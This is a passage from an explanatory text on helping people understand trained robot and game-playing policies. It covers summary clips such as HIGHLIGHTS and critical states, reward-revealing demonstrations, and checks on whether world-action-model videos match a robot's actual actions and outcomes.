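3. The program lets the game run for ten more states and then saves the 40 in memory. The clip therefore shows 29 states of build-up, the important state and ten states of aftermath.
4. It considers no new candidates until 50 states after the chosen one, so that clips don't overlap.

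This takes little time or memory, but because of the fourth step, the program ignores a far more important state if it comes 30 states after a chosen one, even though the clip has already ended by then. Amir and Amir note that the method can easily run on stored recordings instead, which would let a program look for the best set of clips.

A bigger weakness is repetition. In Pac-Man, the most important moments may all be narrow escapes from ghosts. Suppose a summary has four escapes, with importance 90, 88, 87 and 85, and one clip of Pac-Man going for a power pellet, with importance 40. When a new escape scores 86, the basic program removes the pellet clip. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape only with the most similar state in the summary. If that is the escape with importance 85, the new escape replaces it and the pellet clip stays. The variant needs a way to measure how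 similar two states are, which is easy when a short list of numbers describes each state and harder when the agent receives only camera images.

### Picking the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored on average 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. The agents computed their Q-values as weighted sums of seven features rather than with neural networks, but the selection rule uses only the Q-values, so it works the same way for a network.

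In the first experiment, 40 people watched video summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play for them. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Both videos in a pair were made with the same method: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, or clips from the start of play, which is roughly what people see if they watch until they run out of time.

The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. (Odds are the ratio of right choices to wrong ones, so if people chose correctly 60 times out of 100 with random clips, they would do so about 78 times with HIGHLIGHTS.) The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. People who saw the opening clips did worst when comparing the weakest agent with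 the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and several people who saw only that part judged it reckless.

A second experiment, with 48 people, gave a clearer result. HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs of agents, with an overall odds ratio of about 3. The diverse variant beat the basic one on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2. There was no significant difference between the variants on the other two pairs. People often explained their choice by saying they had seen the weaker agent get eaten.

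Well-chosen clips helped people rank agents, but the experiments did not measure fidelity, because nobody had to predict what an agent would do next. Amir and Amir list prediction among the tests still to do. They also point out that people who want to compare two agents might learn more from situations in which the two act differently. Saulières counts 29 works on policy summaries up to 2024, of which most use state-action sequences and only two compare policies.

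Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents in the first experiment, they were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short video assume they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Critical states and the decision to take control

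A passenger in a self-driving car has a different decision to make from someone picking a Pac-Man player. She has to know when to take the wheel. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, chose clips for people in her position. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

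Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. The formula subtracts the average Q-value instead of the lowest, which HIGHLIGHTS subtracts, and this can change the ranking. For the arm's three states above, it gives 1.5, 23.75 and 37.5, so the moment just above the handle now comes first. Three of the four moves are bad there, whereas only one move is very bad when the door is half open, and a trained arm would hardly ever make it.

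Huang and colleagues also give a definition that needs no Q-values. A state is critical if the policy's action probabilities have low entropy there, which means that the policy strongly favours very few actions. This only works if training rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can while still doing the task well. Otherwise the policy may settle on a single action in each state, and every state will look critical. They trained their policies in this way and still found the Q-values more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy in ways that don't affect the outcome.

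To make a summary, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of driving in a simulator and kept the most critical 10% of states. Many of these were nearly the same, so a program sorted them into ten groups by how similar the activity in the network's last hidden layer was. People saw the most critical state from each group and what the car did there.

A viewer can find three faults in such a set. The car may do the wrong thing in a critical state. It may treat a harmless state as critical, for example by strongly preferring to stop at an empty crossing. The set may also lack a dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian crossing away from any crosswalk, which suggests that the policy hasn't learned that the situation matters.

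Huang and colleagues first tested whether 72 participants would notice these faults in Pong. Five groups saw sets of critical states assembled by hand, with at most one fault each, and a sixth was told only that the policy wins 95% of its games. When a set included a wrong action, trust fell sharply. When a critical state was missing, ratings were no lower than for a faultless set, although a policy with this gap would probably miss balls coming from above. These participants were slightly more inclined to take control in the critical situations, but the evidence for this was weak. Even after seeing a faultless set, almost half of participants wanted to take control at a critical moment that the policy could handle.

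The main experiment, with 60 people, used two neural driving policies. One, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed about once every 700 time steps, and the other, trained for 3,000, crashed about once every 640. The crash rates were close partly because the cars could only steer and some crashes were unavoidable, but the second policy failed in a few simple situations that the first handled. People saw either the ten critical states, one minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen states, and then said how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations.

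Only participants who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also tended to trust the better policy more, but the difference was mostly not significant. They were less likely than the other participants to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a success, because people who don't trust a robot interfere unnecessarily. But this reluctance to take control would be dangerous if the policy had a fault that the ten states didn't reveal.

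### Frequent, rare, good and bad moments

Both rules above choose moments when a lot is at stake, so people see an unusual sample of what the agent does. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tried several other reasons for showing a moment:

| Reason | States it selects | What a viewer may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Those the agent visits most or least often | Its routine, or gaps in its experience |
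| Certainty | Those where it nearly always does the same thing, or where its actions vary | What it has learned well, or found hard |
| Value | Those at least as good, or at least as bad, as every state that can follow | How it looks when things go well or badly |
| Sequence | The likeliest route from a bad state to a good one | How it gets out of trouble |

The certainty measure uses counts of past actions. If $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ on which the agent took action $a$, and there are $N$ possible actions, the score is

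$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \hat\pi(a \mid s)$$

A state's uncertainty score is 0 if the agent always does the same thing there and 1 if it takes all actions equally often. If an agent with four possible moves goes up three times out of four and left the rest of the time, the state has a score of 0.41. Sequeira and Gervasio counted actions from training as well as from later play, so an uncertain state can be one that the agent once found difficult and has since mastered.

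For their experiment, they trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river by jumping on logs. One played well. The second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious. The third had received such a large penalty for falling into the river during training that it never jumped onto a log. The researchers made 11 types of summary, most of them with four clips of about five seconds. After excluding five careless participants, they analysed answers from 77 people, each of whom saw six types of summary for all three frogs. Among other things, people had to say where each frog spent its time. The researchers compared the answers with the truth on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference:

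| Clips shown | Good player | Overcautious frog | Frog that avoids water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good moments only | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bad moments only | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Half certain, half uncertain | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| One of each type (six clips) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Clips of good moments gave people a fair picture of the frog that played well but misled them about the other two. Clips of bad moments worked well only for the frog that avoided water. The mixed summaries were seldom the best for any one frog, but they were never much worse than the best. A mixture is therefore the safer choice for someone who has to pick clips before knowing whether a policy is any good.

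People did badly on another question, about where the frog that avoided water needed practice. The scoring may partly explain this, because it judged answers by the number of deaths in each part of the screen. This frog never died in the river because it never went in, so the scoring counted the river as a wrong answer, even though it was a sensible one.

Frequency and certainty are also harder to measure for most neural policies. The frogs' observations had four features with six possible values each, so the same observation recurred often and a program could count it. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so a developer would have to group similar images before counting them, and the counts would depend on the grouping method.

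### Demonstrations that reveal the reward

In *machine teaching*, the program looks for the examples that would best allow a viewer to infer the agent's reward.

Suppose a delivery robot pays 1 point for each step and an unknown extra amount $m$ for each muddy square. On one map, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one muddy square, at a cost of $4 + m$. A dry detour takes six steps. The robot takes the detour, so a viewer who assumes that it chooses the cheapest route can conclude that

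$$6 \le 4 + m, \quad\text{so}\quad m \ge 2$$

On a second map, the dry detour takes eight steps and the robot goes through the mud, so $4 + m \le 8$ and $m$ is at most 4. The viewer now knows from two clips that the robot loses between 2 and 4 points for crossing a muddy square, and can predict that it will never take a ten-step detour to avoid a single muddy square on a four-step route. A third clip with no mud in it would not narrow this range.

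In general, each demonstration rules out some rewards:

$$w^\top(\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{other}}) \ge 0$$

The vector $w$ contains the weight of each feature in the reward, such as steps or mud. Each $\mu$ contains the expected totals of those features for a way of acting, with later steps counting for less if the agent discounts them. In the first map, the weights are $-1$ for a step and $-m$ for mud, so the formula again gives $m - 2 \ge 0$. The weights that remain after every demonstration are those under which all the observed behaviour makes sense. The algorithm that Lage and colleagues used for readers who infer goals finds all the constraints implied by the full policy, then picks the demonstrations that cover the most constraints until it reaches the length limit.

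Close decisions are especially useful here. We learn more about $m$ from a robot that takes two extra steps to avoid mud than from one that avoids it without a detour. HIGHLIGHTS doesn't select for close decisions, and leaves them out if no available action is much worse than the best one.

The method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the viewer can recognize. It also requires the agent to be good at earning that reward, which neural policies often are not. If the arm has learned to open most doors but not stiff ones, a viewer who correctly infers that it is trying to open doors will wrongly predict that it can open a stiff one.

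Researchers can also describe the reward to people directly. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, expected a list of features and weights to work better than demonstrations for simple tasks and worse for complex ones, and proposed an experiment to test this. As a simple demonstration, they planned to show people the best and worst routes.

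### Learning from a robot's mistakes

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a thesis made public in August 2026, tested whether wrong examples help people learn a robot's policy. The idea came from mathematics lessons, where pupils who explain and correct a faulty solution tend to remember the method longer. Narayan taught 39 people how two simulated robots behave. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package and deal with mud and recharging stations on the way. The other had to reach a goal and could pick up a skateboard to lower the penalty for each step. She replaced the mud and the other objects with plain shapes so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

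The lessons followed a machine-teaching curriculum from earlier research. To build it, a program had kept a large set of guesses about what a learner might believe the reward to be. After each demonstration, guesses that fitted it gained weight and the others lost weight, increasingly so the further they were from fitting. The program could then choose demonstrations that corrected beliefs people were likely to hold. Everyone in Narayan's study saw the same set of demonstrations, although the order of the two robots was random. The groups differed only in the practice tests:

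- In the control group, 14 people drew the route they expected the robot to take on a new map.
- In the self-explanation group, 13 people drew the route and explained it in writing.
- In the erroneous-example group, 12 people saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one. The wrong routes came from the most common mistakes in an earlier study.

Anyone who got a practice test wrong saw the right answer next to their own. All participants then took a final test without explanations, and 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

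The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly, either immediately ($p = 0.53$) or a day later ($p = 0.87$), or in how much reward the robot would have lost by following their wrong routes. They also found the lessons about equally helpful and equally tiring. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the control group got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that explanations and wrong examples improve memory, but this difference was not significant either, and only eight people from the self-explanation group returned for the second test. She estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. For now, the study gives no good reason to include a robot's mistakes in a lesson or to omit them.

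The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, as machine teaching assumes people do, and only two mostly copied what they had seen. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted the robots' routes better than the rest. Narayan can't tell whether reasoning this way helped them or people who are good at such puzzles do it anyway.

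### When the viewer reasons differently

Not everyone infers goals. In Lage and colleagues' HIV simulator, most people compared examples and only one described inferring a goal. In their grid world, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described comparing examples, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on comparison when a task is unfamiliar. The lessons in Narayan's study may also have encouraged people to think about rewards, because the demonstrations were chosen to reveal them.

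This matters because a set of examples that suits one way of reasoning can be nearly useless for the other. To choose examples for an imitating reader, Lage and colleagues used a model in which each known action spreads to similar situations. A program added one example at a time, always the one that left the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. They then gave each summary to both simulated readers. For the summaries that they later showed to people, the readers predicted this share of the agent's other actions:

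| Task and summary | Imitating reader | Goal-inferring reader |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, chosen for imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV, chosen for goal inference | 76% | 91% |
| Grid world, chosen for imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Grid world, chosen for goal inference | 24% | 91% |

A mismatch lowered the simulated readers' scores by 13 to 71 percentage points. It lowered people's scores by 12 points in the HIV simulator and by almost nothing in the grid world.

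HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-state method don't use a reader model. They select moments that matter to the agent's return, whether or not a person could work out the agent's other actions from them. Lage and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and letting people help choose the examples, since even viewers of the same task reason differently.

### Moments the agent misjudges

A method that ranks states by the agent's own Q-values can miss important moments when those values are wrong. Suppose someone has left a glass next to the door, and the arm never encountered a glass in training. The agent rates its four moves at 60, 59, 58 and 57, just as it would in empty space, so the importance is 3 and the moment gets no clip. But one of the moves would smash the glass, for a return of −100. With the true values, the importance would be 160, and this moment should be the first one shown.

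Amir and Amir recognize this problem and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. That would help if another agent had learned about glasses, but not if they had all trained in the same empty room. Amir and Amir's own results may show a milder form of the problem. People significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best-trained agent, and one explanation in the paper is that the weaker agents' Q-values were less accurate. If so, the summaries are least useful for the weaker agents, whose policies most need checking.

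Huang and colleagues leave it to the viewer to notice what is missing from the ten examples. The viewer has to know the task well enough to list the dangerous situations, then judge from the examples whether the policy would have treated each one as critical. Huang and colleagues call this a significant burden, and their Pong experiment suggests that people don't manage it reliably even in a simple game. A developer can do part of this work by setting up situations that experts consider dangerous and filming what the policy does in them, regardless of its Q-values.

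Some policies, such as a VLA trained only to copy recorded demonstrations, output actions without estimating their returns, so they have no Q-values to rank. Their developers would have to train a second network to estimate returns, or choose clips in some other way.

### Too many actions to compare

The importance score compares the best action with the worst, which makes sense in Pac-Man, where there are at most four actions. Amir and Amir warn that this comparison may not make sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. For example, almost any moment near a door looks important if one of the possible actions is driving the arm into the frame at full speed.

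Huang and colleagues handled continuous steering by dividing the range into 200 possible actions. This works for a single number, but the door-opening arm sets seven joint speeds at once, and 200 values for each would give about $10^{16}$ combinations to check in every state. Sampling a few hundred random actions is more practical. It suits the formula with the average better than the one with the minimum, because the average stabilises as the sample grows, whereas the lowest value found can keep falling.

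For some networks, importance could be measured without a list of actions. The Q-values of the door-opening arm, for example, form a dome over the possible joint speeds. The steeper the dome, the more a small departure from the chosen action lowers the Q-value, so steepness could serve as the measure. It would show where precision matters, but not necessarily where a completely different action would be disastrous.

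### What viewers have to work out for themselves

Even a well-chosen clip shows only one event, and the viewer has to infer the policy's rule from it. If a robot arm stops short of a shiny handle, the cause could be the reflection, the height of the handle or a stiff joint. A second clip with a dull handle at the same height would help show whether the reflection was the cause, but a program that ranks moments by importance isn't designed to look for such comparisons.

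Clips also give a poor idea of how often things happen. If Pac-Man gets eaten in one of five clips, it doesn't necessarily get eaten in a fifth of all dangerous situations, because the program picked the clips for being extreme. Amir and Amir noticed that people sometimes based their choice on a single event, and recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. A caption such as "seen in 3 of 50 games" would do this and take almost no time to read.

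## Videos of what the policy expects to happen

Clips of past behaviour show only events that were recorded, but some newer systems generate video of events that have not happened. They do this in one of two ways. A policy may predict the next few seconds while choosing an action, which produces a *predicted future*. Alternatively, a developer may connect a trained policy to a separate network that simulates the robot's surroundings, and record what the policy does there. This recording is a *simulated rollout*, and it can start from a situation nobody has filmed, such as the door with a glass next to it.

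The networks behind these videos have confusingly similar names. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines a *world model* as a model that predicts what a robot will observe, or what state its surroundings will be in, after a given action. It cannot control a robot by itself. A *world action model* is a policy that combines choosing actions with predicting future video. Some of these policies predict video only during training, so they may not produce any video to watch when they control a robot.

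### Four ways to combine video with action

Zhang and colleagues' tutorial sorts world action models into four designs. Let $o$ be the current observation, $g$ the written instruction, $v$ the future video and $a$ the actions.

In the *imagine-then-execute* design, one network generates a video of the task and another works out which actions would produce it:

$$p(v, a \mid o, g) = p(v \mid o, g)\; p(a \mid o, v)$$

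The network that turns the video into actions is an *inverse dynamics model*. If the video shows the hook landing on the door handle, this network outputs joint speeds that should bring the hook there. A person can watch the video before the arm moves, and the action depends on that video. Since $g$ is missing from the last factor, the inverse dynamics model gets information about the task only through the video, much as the low-level network in *Dot-to-Dot* gets information about the goal only through the subgoal. Some versions also give it the instruction, so it could rely less on the video. Errors in the video carry over to the actions, so if the video puts the handle 2 cm too high, the arm will probably reach too high.

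Generating a full video takes many rounds of noise removal. Policies that *condition on video features* avoid most of this work by passing intermediate values from the video network to the action network. They don't produce a finished video. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to tell whether the policy uses information about the future or just features that tend to accompany the task.

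In *joint generation*, a single network produces the video and the actions together. A person can inspect the video, and training encourages the two outputs to agree, but neither is computed from the other. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such model, Cosmos 3, to control a simulated household robot. The system completed 41.2% of test runs across 100 tasks and came second in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge. It predicts about two seconds at a time. Before the robot moves, the system combines several candidate action sequences and adjusts their timing and the gripper commands, so a video generated with one candidate would not exactly match what the robot does.

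The last design uses *video prediction only in training*. The network learns to predict video and actions, and developers then remove the video part. They hope that learning to predict video has taught the rest of the network something about how objects move.

| Design | Is there a video to inspect? | Does the action depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine then execute | Yes | Yes, though the action network may also use other inputs |
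| Conditioning on video features | No, only intermediate values | It depends on those values |
| Joint generation | Yes | Partly, because the network produces both together |
| Video prediction only in training | No | No |

### Does the policy need the video?

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether world action models benefit from learning to predict video or from generating it at run time. They built several versions of a policy around the same pretrained video network. The version called Fast-WAM predicts video only during training. Even then, its action part can use the current image but not future frames, so it loses no input when those frames are absent at run time. Two other versions generate video at run time, and a control version never trains on video prediction for the robot tasks.

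They tested the policies on RoboTwin, which has more than 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and on 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO:

| Version | Success on RoboTwin | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (video in training only) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint generation | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Imagine then execute | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing video training lowered average scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and about 4 on LIBERO, while skipping video generation at run time changed them by at most 1.2 points, sometimes for the better. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time, and the three versions with it all did much better, with similar results. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce a set of actions, compared with 810 for the imagine-then-execute version, so developers have a good reason to remove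 the video that a person might have watched.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials and the joint version in 3%. Fast-WAM also did much better at pressing a stapler, but both versions that generate video at run time did better at moving a can to a pot.

These tests closely resembled the training data. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two approaches on tasks that the policies had not seen in training. Both the imagine-then-execute policy and the Fast-WAM policy used the same video network and were trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robots. On three simulated tasks, the policy that generated video succeeded in 96.7% of trials and Fast-WAM in 9.2%. On three real tasks, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. In one real task, Fast-WAM put at least one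 of three blocks into a bowl in 80% of trials, but never all three.

The exact percentages are uncertain because each task had 20 trials, but the gap is too large to be chance. The gap was much smaller when Kapoor and colleagues trained on LIBERO and then changed the objects, positions or instructions. Across these changes, the success rate averaged 51.6% with run-time video and 44.5% without it when the video and action networks trained together.

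*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference on seven unseen RoboTwin tasks, where Fast-WAM averaged 8.4% and Cosmos 3 averaged 31.6%. This is weaker evidence because generating video is not the only difference between the two models. LingBot-VA, which also predicts the future before it outputs actions, reached only 10.4%.

The policy may not need a finished video, even on unfamiliar tasks. A video network of this kind turns a block of random noise into a video, and each block leads to one future. Kapoor and colleagues trained their network to extract useful information about that future from the noise in a single pass, without generating any frames. They report success close to that of the imagine-then-execute policy in about a sixth of the time. A developer could in principle generate the full video from the same noise later, to show a person roughly which future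 went with the action.

### Can a person read the video as the policy's plan?

A developer could switch Fast-WAM's video part back on and display its output, but the actions would be the same without it, so the video and the actions could easily disagree. In the unseen tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that the underlying video network could still predict plausible futures, while Fast-WAM handled objects unrelated to the instruction or gave up on the right object after missing a grasp. A display might have shown blocks going into a bowl while the robot reached for something else.

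An imagine-then-execute video is more plausibly a plan, because the action network receives it as an input. The large gap in success rates on unseen tasks suggests that the network uses the video when the situation is unfamiliar. In familiar situations, the success rates are nearly equal, so it is unclear whether the network uses the video. The action network in Yuan and colleagues' version also receives the current image and the instruction, which are enough for Fast-WAM to perform the tasks.

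A more direct test is to replace the video, change nothing else, and see whether the arm follows the replacement. MolmoAct's paths still need the same test, and the same question arises for text that a policy writes before it acts. If the arm follows the replacement, it is reasonable to call the video a plan, though only for the next few seconds, and the policy may generate a different one after its next observation.

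### Comparing the video with what happens next

A simpler check is to let the robot act and compare the predicted frames with the real ones. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, give each prediction a consistency score:

$$c_t = \exp\big(-\alpha \cdot d(o_{t+\Delta},\ \hat{o}_{t+\Delta})\big)$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+\Delta}$ is the frame the policy predicted for $\Delta$ steps ahead, and $o_{t+\Delta}$ is the frame the camera recorded after the robot carried out the predicted actions. The distance $d$ is the mean squared difference between compressed versions of the two frames, which makes the score less sensitive to changes in single pixels. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.1, so distances of 0, 2 and 10 give scores of 1, 0.82 and 0.37. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so 0.82 does not mean the video is 82% correct.

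Ruan and colleagues tested Cosmos-Policy, which generates video and actions jointly, on simulated kitchen tasks, and LingBot-VA on RoboTwin. Some tasks are easier to predict than others, so they compared each run with other runs of the same task. Successful runs had higher scores than failed ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. The mismatches often mattered to the task. In one, the policy predicted that the gripper would grasp an object, but it didn't. In another, the policy predicted that a door would be closed, but it was open.

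The researchers also tested how well the score separates success from failure. A randomly chosen successful run had a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run about 77% of the time for Cosmos-Policy and 88% for LingBot-VA. But they calculated these figures only for tasks in which successful runs had the higher average score. Someone with a new task doesn't know in advance whether it belongs to this group, so the figures overstate how well the check would work on it.

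In the remaining tasks, failed runs could score higher than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues trace many of these cases to what they call *background collapse*. For example, if the door-opening arm stalls in front of the handle and the policy predicts that nothing will move, the policy gets a high score for a correct prediction even though the arm is failing. Successful movements are harder to predict and may score lower. One way to spot such cases is to use the same distance to measure how much the scene changes between the current frame and the later one. If almost nothing has moved, a high consistency score is little evidence that the run is succeeding.

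This check comes too late to tell a bystander whether the current video is right, but after a series of low scores they could decide not to rely on the next one. Ruan and colleagues also tried a substitute that works before the robot moves. The policy generates eight candidate futures, and the program picks the one closest to their average. This raised the success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% in the kitchen tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on RoboTwin. The method could fail if the candidates split into two groups, just as averaging a path to the left of a vase with one to the right can give a path through it. It could also fail if most of the candidates share the same mistake.

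### Comparing the video with the proposed actions

Another check that works in advance is to ask whether the video and the actions describe the same movement. Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, use a separate inverse dynamics model for this. It watches the imagined video and infers the actions that would have produced the robot's motion. A program then compares the inferred actions $\tilde{a}$ with the actions $a$ that the policy proposed:

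$$L = \frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{|\tilde{a}_{h,j} - a_{h,j}|}{\sigma_j}, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-L} + \tfrac{1}{2}G$$

There are $H$ time steps and $d$ continuous controls, such as joint speeds. Dividing by $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of each control in the training data, puts the controls on the same scale. $G$ is the share of time steps at which the inferred and proposed gripper commands match, either both open or both closed. If the continuous controls differ by half a standard deviation on average and the gripper commands match at 28 of 32 steps, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.61) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.875) = 0.74$.

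Ahmed and colleagues' selector, WISE, adds this score to two others. One measures whether the actions are smooth and within the robot's limits, and the other estimates how much progress the imagined video shows. The policy generates four candidates, and the robot carries out the one with the highest total. The success rate rose from 6.0% to 24.0% for Cosmos 3 Edge on ten tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, and from 75.1% to 78.3% for DreamZero on LIBERO.

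Agreement between video and actions accounts for only part of the improvement. On RoboLab, choosing candidates by this score alone succeeded in 16.0% of runs, while choosing by progress alone succeeded in 20.0%. Each method had only 50 runs, so the difference between 20.0% and 24.0% is two successes. The checks also make runs take about three and a half times as long as with a single candidate.

Ahmed and colleagues say that the score doesn't show that the imagined future will come true. In one of their examples, the video shows a banana staying near the gripper, but during execution the robot knocks it away. A video can show exactly the arm movement that the actions will produce and still be wrong about what happens to the banana. The inverse dynamics model can also make mistakes, since it learned from real recordings but is applied to generated ones.

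Zhou and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide which generated runs are good enough to train on. A vision-language model first checks whether the video shows the task being completed. An inverse dynamics model then infers the actions from the video, and the program discards the run if the inferred actions differ too much from the proposed ones. In a task where a robot had to put ducks into matching bowls, one video failed the first check because the blue duck ended up in the pink bowl. Another video showed success, but the proposed actions did not match it. After four rounds of training on runs that passed both checks, Cosmos 3's success rate on the seven unseen tasks rose from 26.9% to 68.0%. This is good evidence that the filtered runs are useful for training, though it doesn't show how often a video that passes will come true.

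### Running a policy inside a learned simulator

A simulated rollout doesn't require the policy to predict anything. A developer supplies a starting image $\hat{o}_0$ and an instruction $g$, and the policy $\pi$ and the world model $W$ take turns:

$$A_t = \pi(\hat{o}_t, g), \qquad \hat{O}_t \sim W(\,\cdot \mid \hat{o}_t, A_t)$$

The policy outputs a short sequence of actions $A_t$. The world model generates a video $\hat{O}_t$ of what would follow, and the last frame becomes the policy's next observation. Repeating this gives a video of the whole task. The policy chooses all the actions, but after the first sequence, it chooses them in response to generated images.

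Errors can therefore change what the policy does. Suppose the hook should stop 1 cm above the door handle, but the simulator draws it on the handle. The policy receives an image of a hooked handle and pulls, and the simulator draws the door swinging open. With a real door, the next image would have shown the hook hanging free, and the policy might have lowered it and tried again. After the wrong frame, the video shows the policy responding to a situation that would not have occurred. Small flaws in a generated image may also make the policy act differently than it would on a real one.

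*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) addresses one cause of such errors. A slight change in how a gripper approaches a cube can decide whether it grasps the cube, misses it or pushes it away, but existing simulators often generate nearly the same video for all three. The paper's method, AFFECT, collects recordings in which a program adds small, known disturbances to a robot's actions, then trains the simulator to respond to them as the real scene did. If harder pushes moved objects further in the recordings, they should move objects further by about the same amount in the generated videos.

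The researchers tested the result by running several policies both on real robots and in the simulator, then comparing the success rates. For the DreamDojo simulator in the DROID robot set-up, AFFECT raised the correlation between simulated and real success from 0.47 to 0.79. On a two-armed robot, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.49, even though one standard measure of video realism got slightly worse.

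A correlation of 0.79 makes a simulator useful for comparing policies, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular video is right. If a simulator overstated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would be perfect, but someone deciding whether to install the door-opening arm would think it far more reliable than it is.

### Why a convincing video can support the wrong conclusion

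A sharp, realistic video can show an action succeeding when it would actually fail, though people may take the sharpness as a sign that the simulator understands the scene. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*. In one example, a simulated arm has to move its red tip to a target. One world model generates a sharp video in which an action brings the tip to the target, but the arm misses when it carries out that action. Another model generates videos with a blurred arm and ghostly copies of it, yet the action chosen from those videos is the best available.

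They measured the quality of decisions by *regret*, the amount lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one. On their scale, the best available action has a regret of 0 and a random action averages 1. In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, the similarity between generated and real frames had almost no relation to regret within any one world model (a correlation of about −0.03). Across their experiments, the standard model's videos were more realistic than those of the models they had improved for decision-making, but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

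The main cause was missing training data. If nearly every recording shows a robot pushing a block in the usual way, a world model learns what usually happens. It can still generate a clean video of an unusual push, but its training data contains little evidence about where the block will go. Kim and colleagues varied the share of training clips that contained anything but the default action. When that share was only 0.5%, decisions were poor, and generating more videos of each action hardly helped, since sixteen videos that all show a block reaching its target may repeat the same mistake.

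Their alternative is to estimate from the training data whether a decision deserves trust. For each alternative action $b$, they calculate

$$\text{Cert}_b = \hat{u}_\pi - \hat{u}_b - \hat{\varepsilon}\,\lVert \hat{\alpha}_b - \hat{\alpha}_\pi \rVert$$

The first two terms give the predicted advantage of the planner's choice over $b$. The last term subtracts a penalty that grows with the model's estimated error $\hat{\varepsilon}$ and with the rarity of the actions in the training data. A decision passes if the result does not fall below a small negative limit for any alternative that the data cover well enough. In the block-pushing task, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers instead trusted the 22% of decisions whose frames looked most accurate, regret was 0.49, higher than for the remaining 78%.

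In these experiments a program chooses the actions, but a person judging a policy from simulated rollouts faces the same problem. A simulator trained on recordings in which the hook nearly always holds may show it holding on a greasy handle too. The best remedy in the block-pushing task was to record the actions that the data lacked. Adding 300 new clips of them reduced regret at the lowest level of coverage from 0.73 to 0.29.

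## Sentences written about a policy after training

A sentence can directly state a rule that viewers would have to work out from video clips of, say, a robot arm at a door. For example, "The arm pulls once its hook is on the handle" covers thousands of the policy's decisions.

A separate program writes these sentences after studying the trained policy. The policy doesn't use them, so the robot can work perfectly even when they are wrong. How much to trust a sentence therefore depends mostly on the evidence behind it, which may be a table of logical conditions, a log of past behaviour or a simplified copy of the policy. Some VLAs also write text before they act, which raises different problems.

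### Filling in a template

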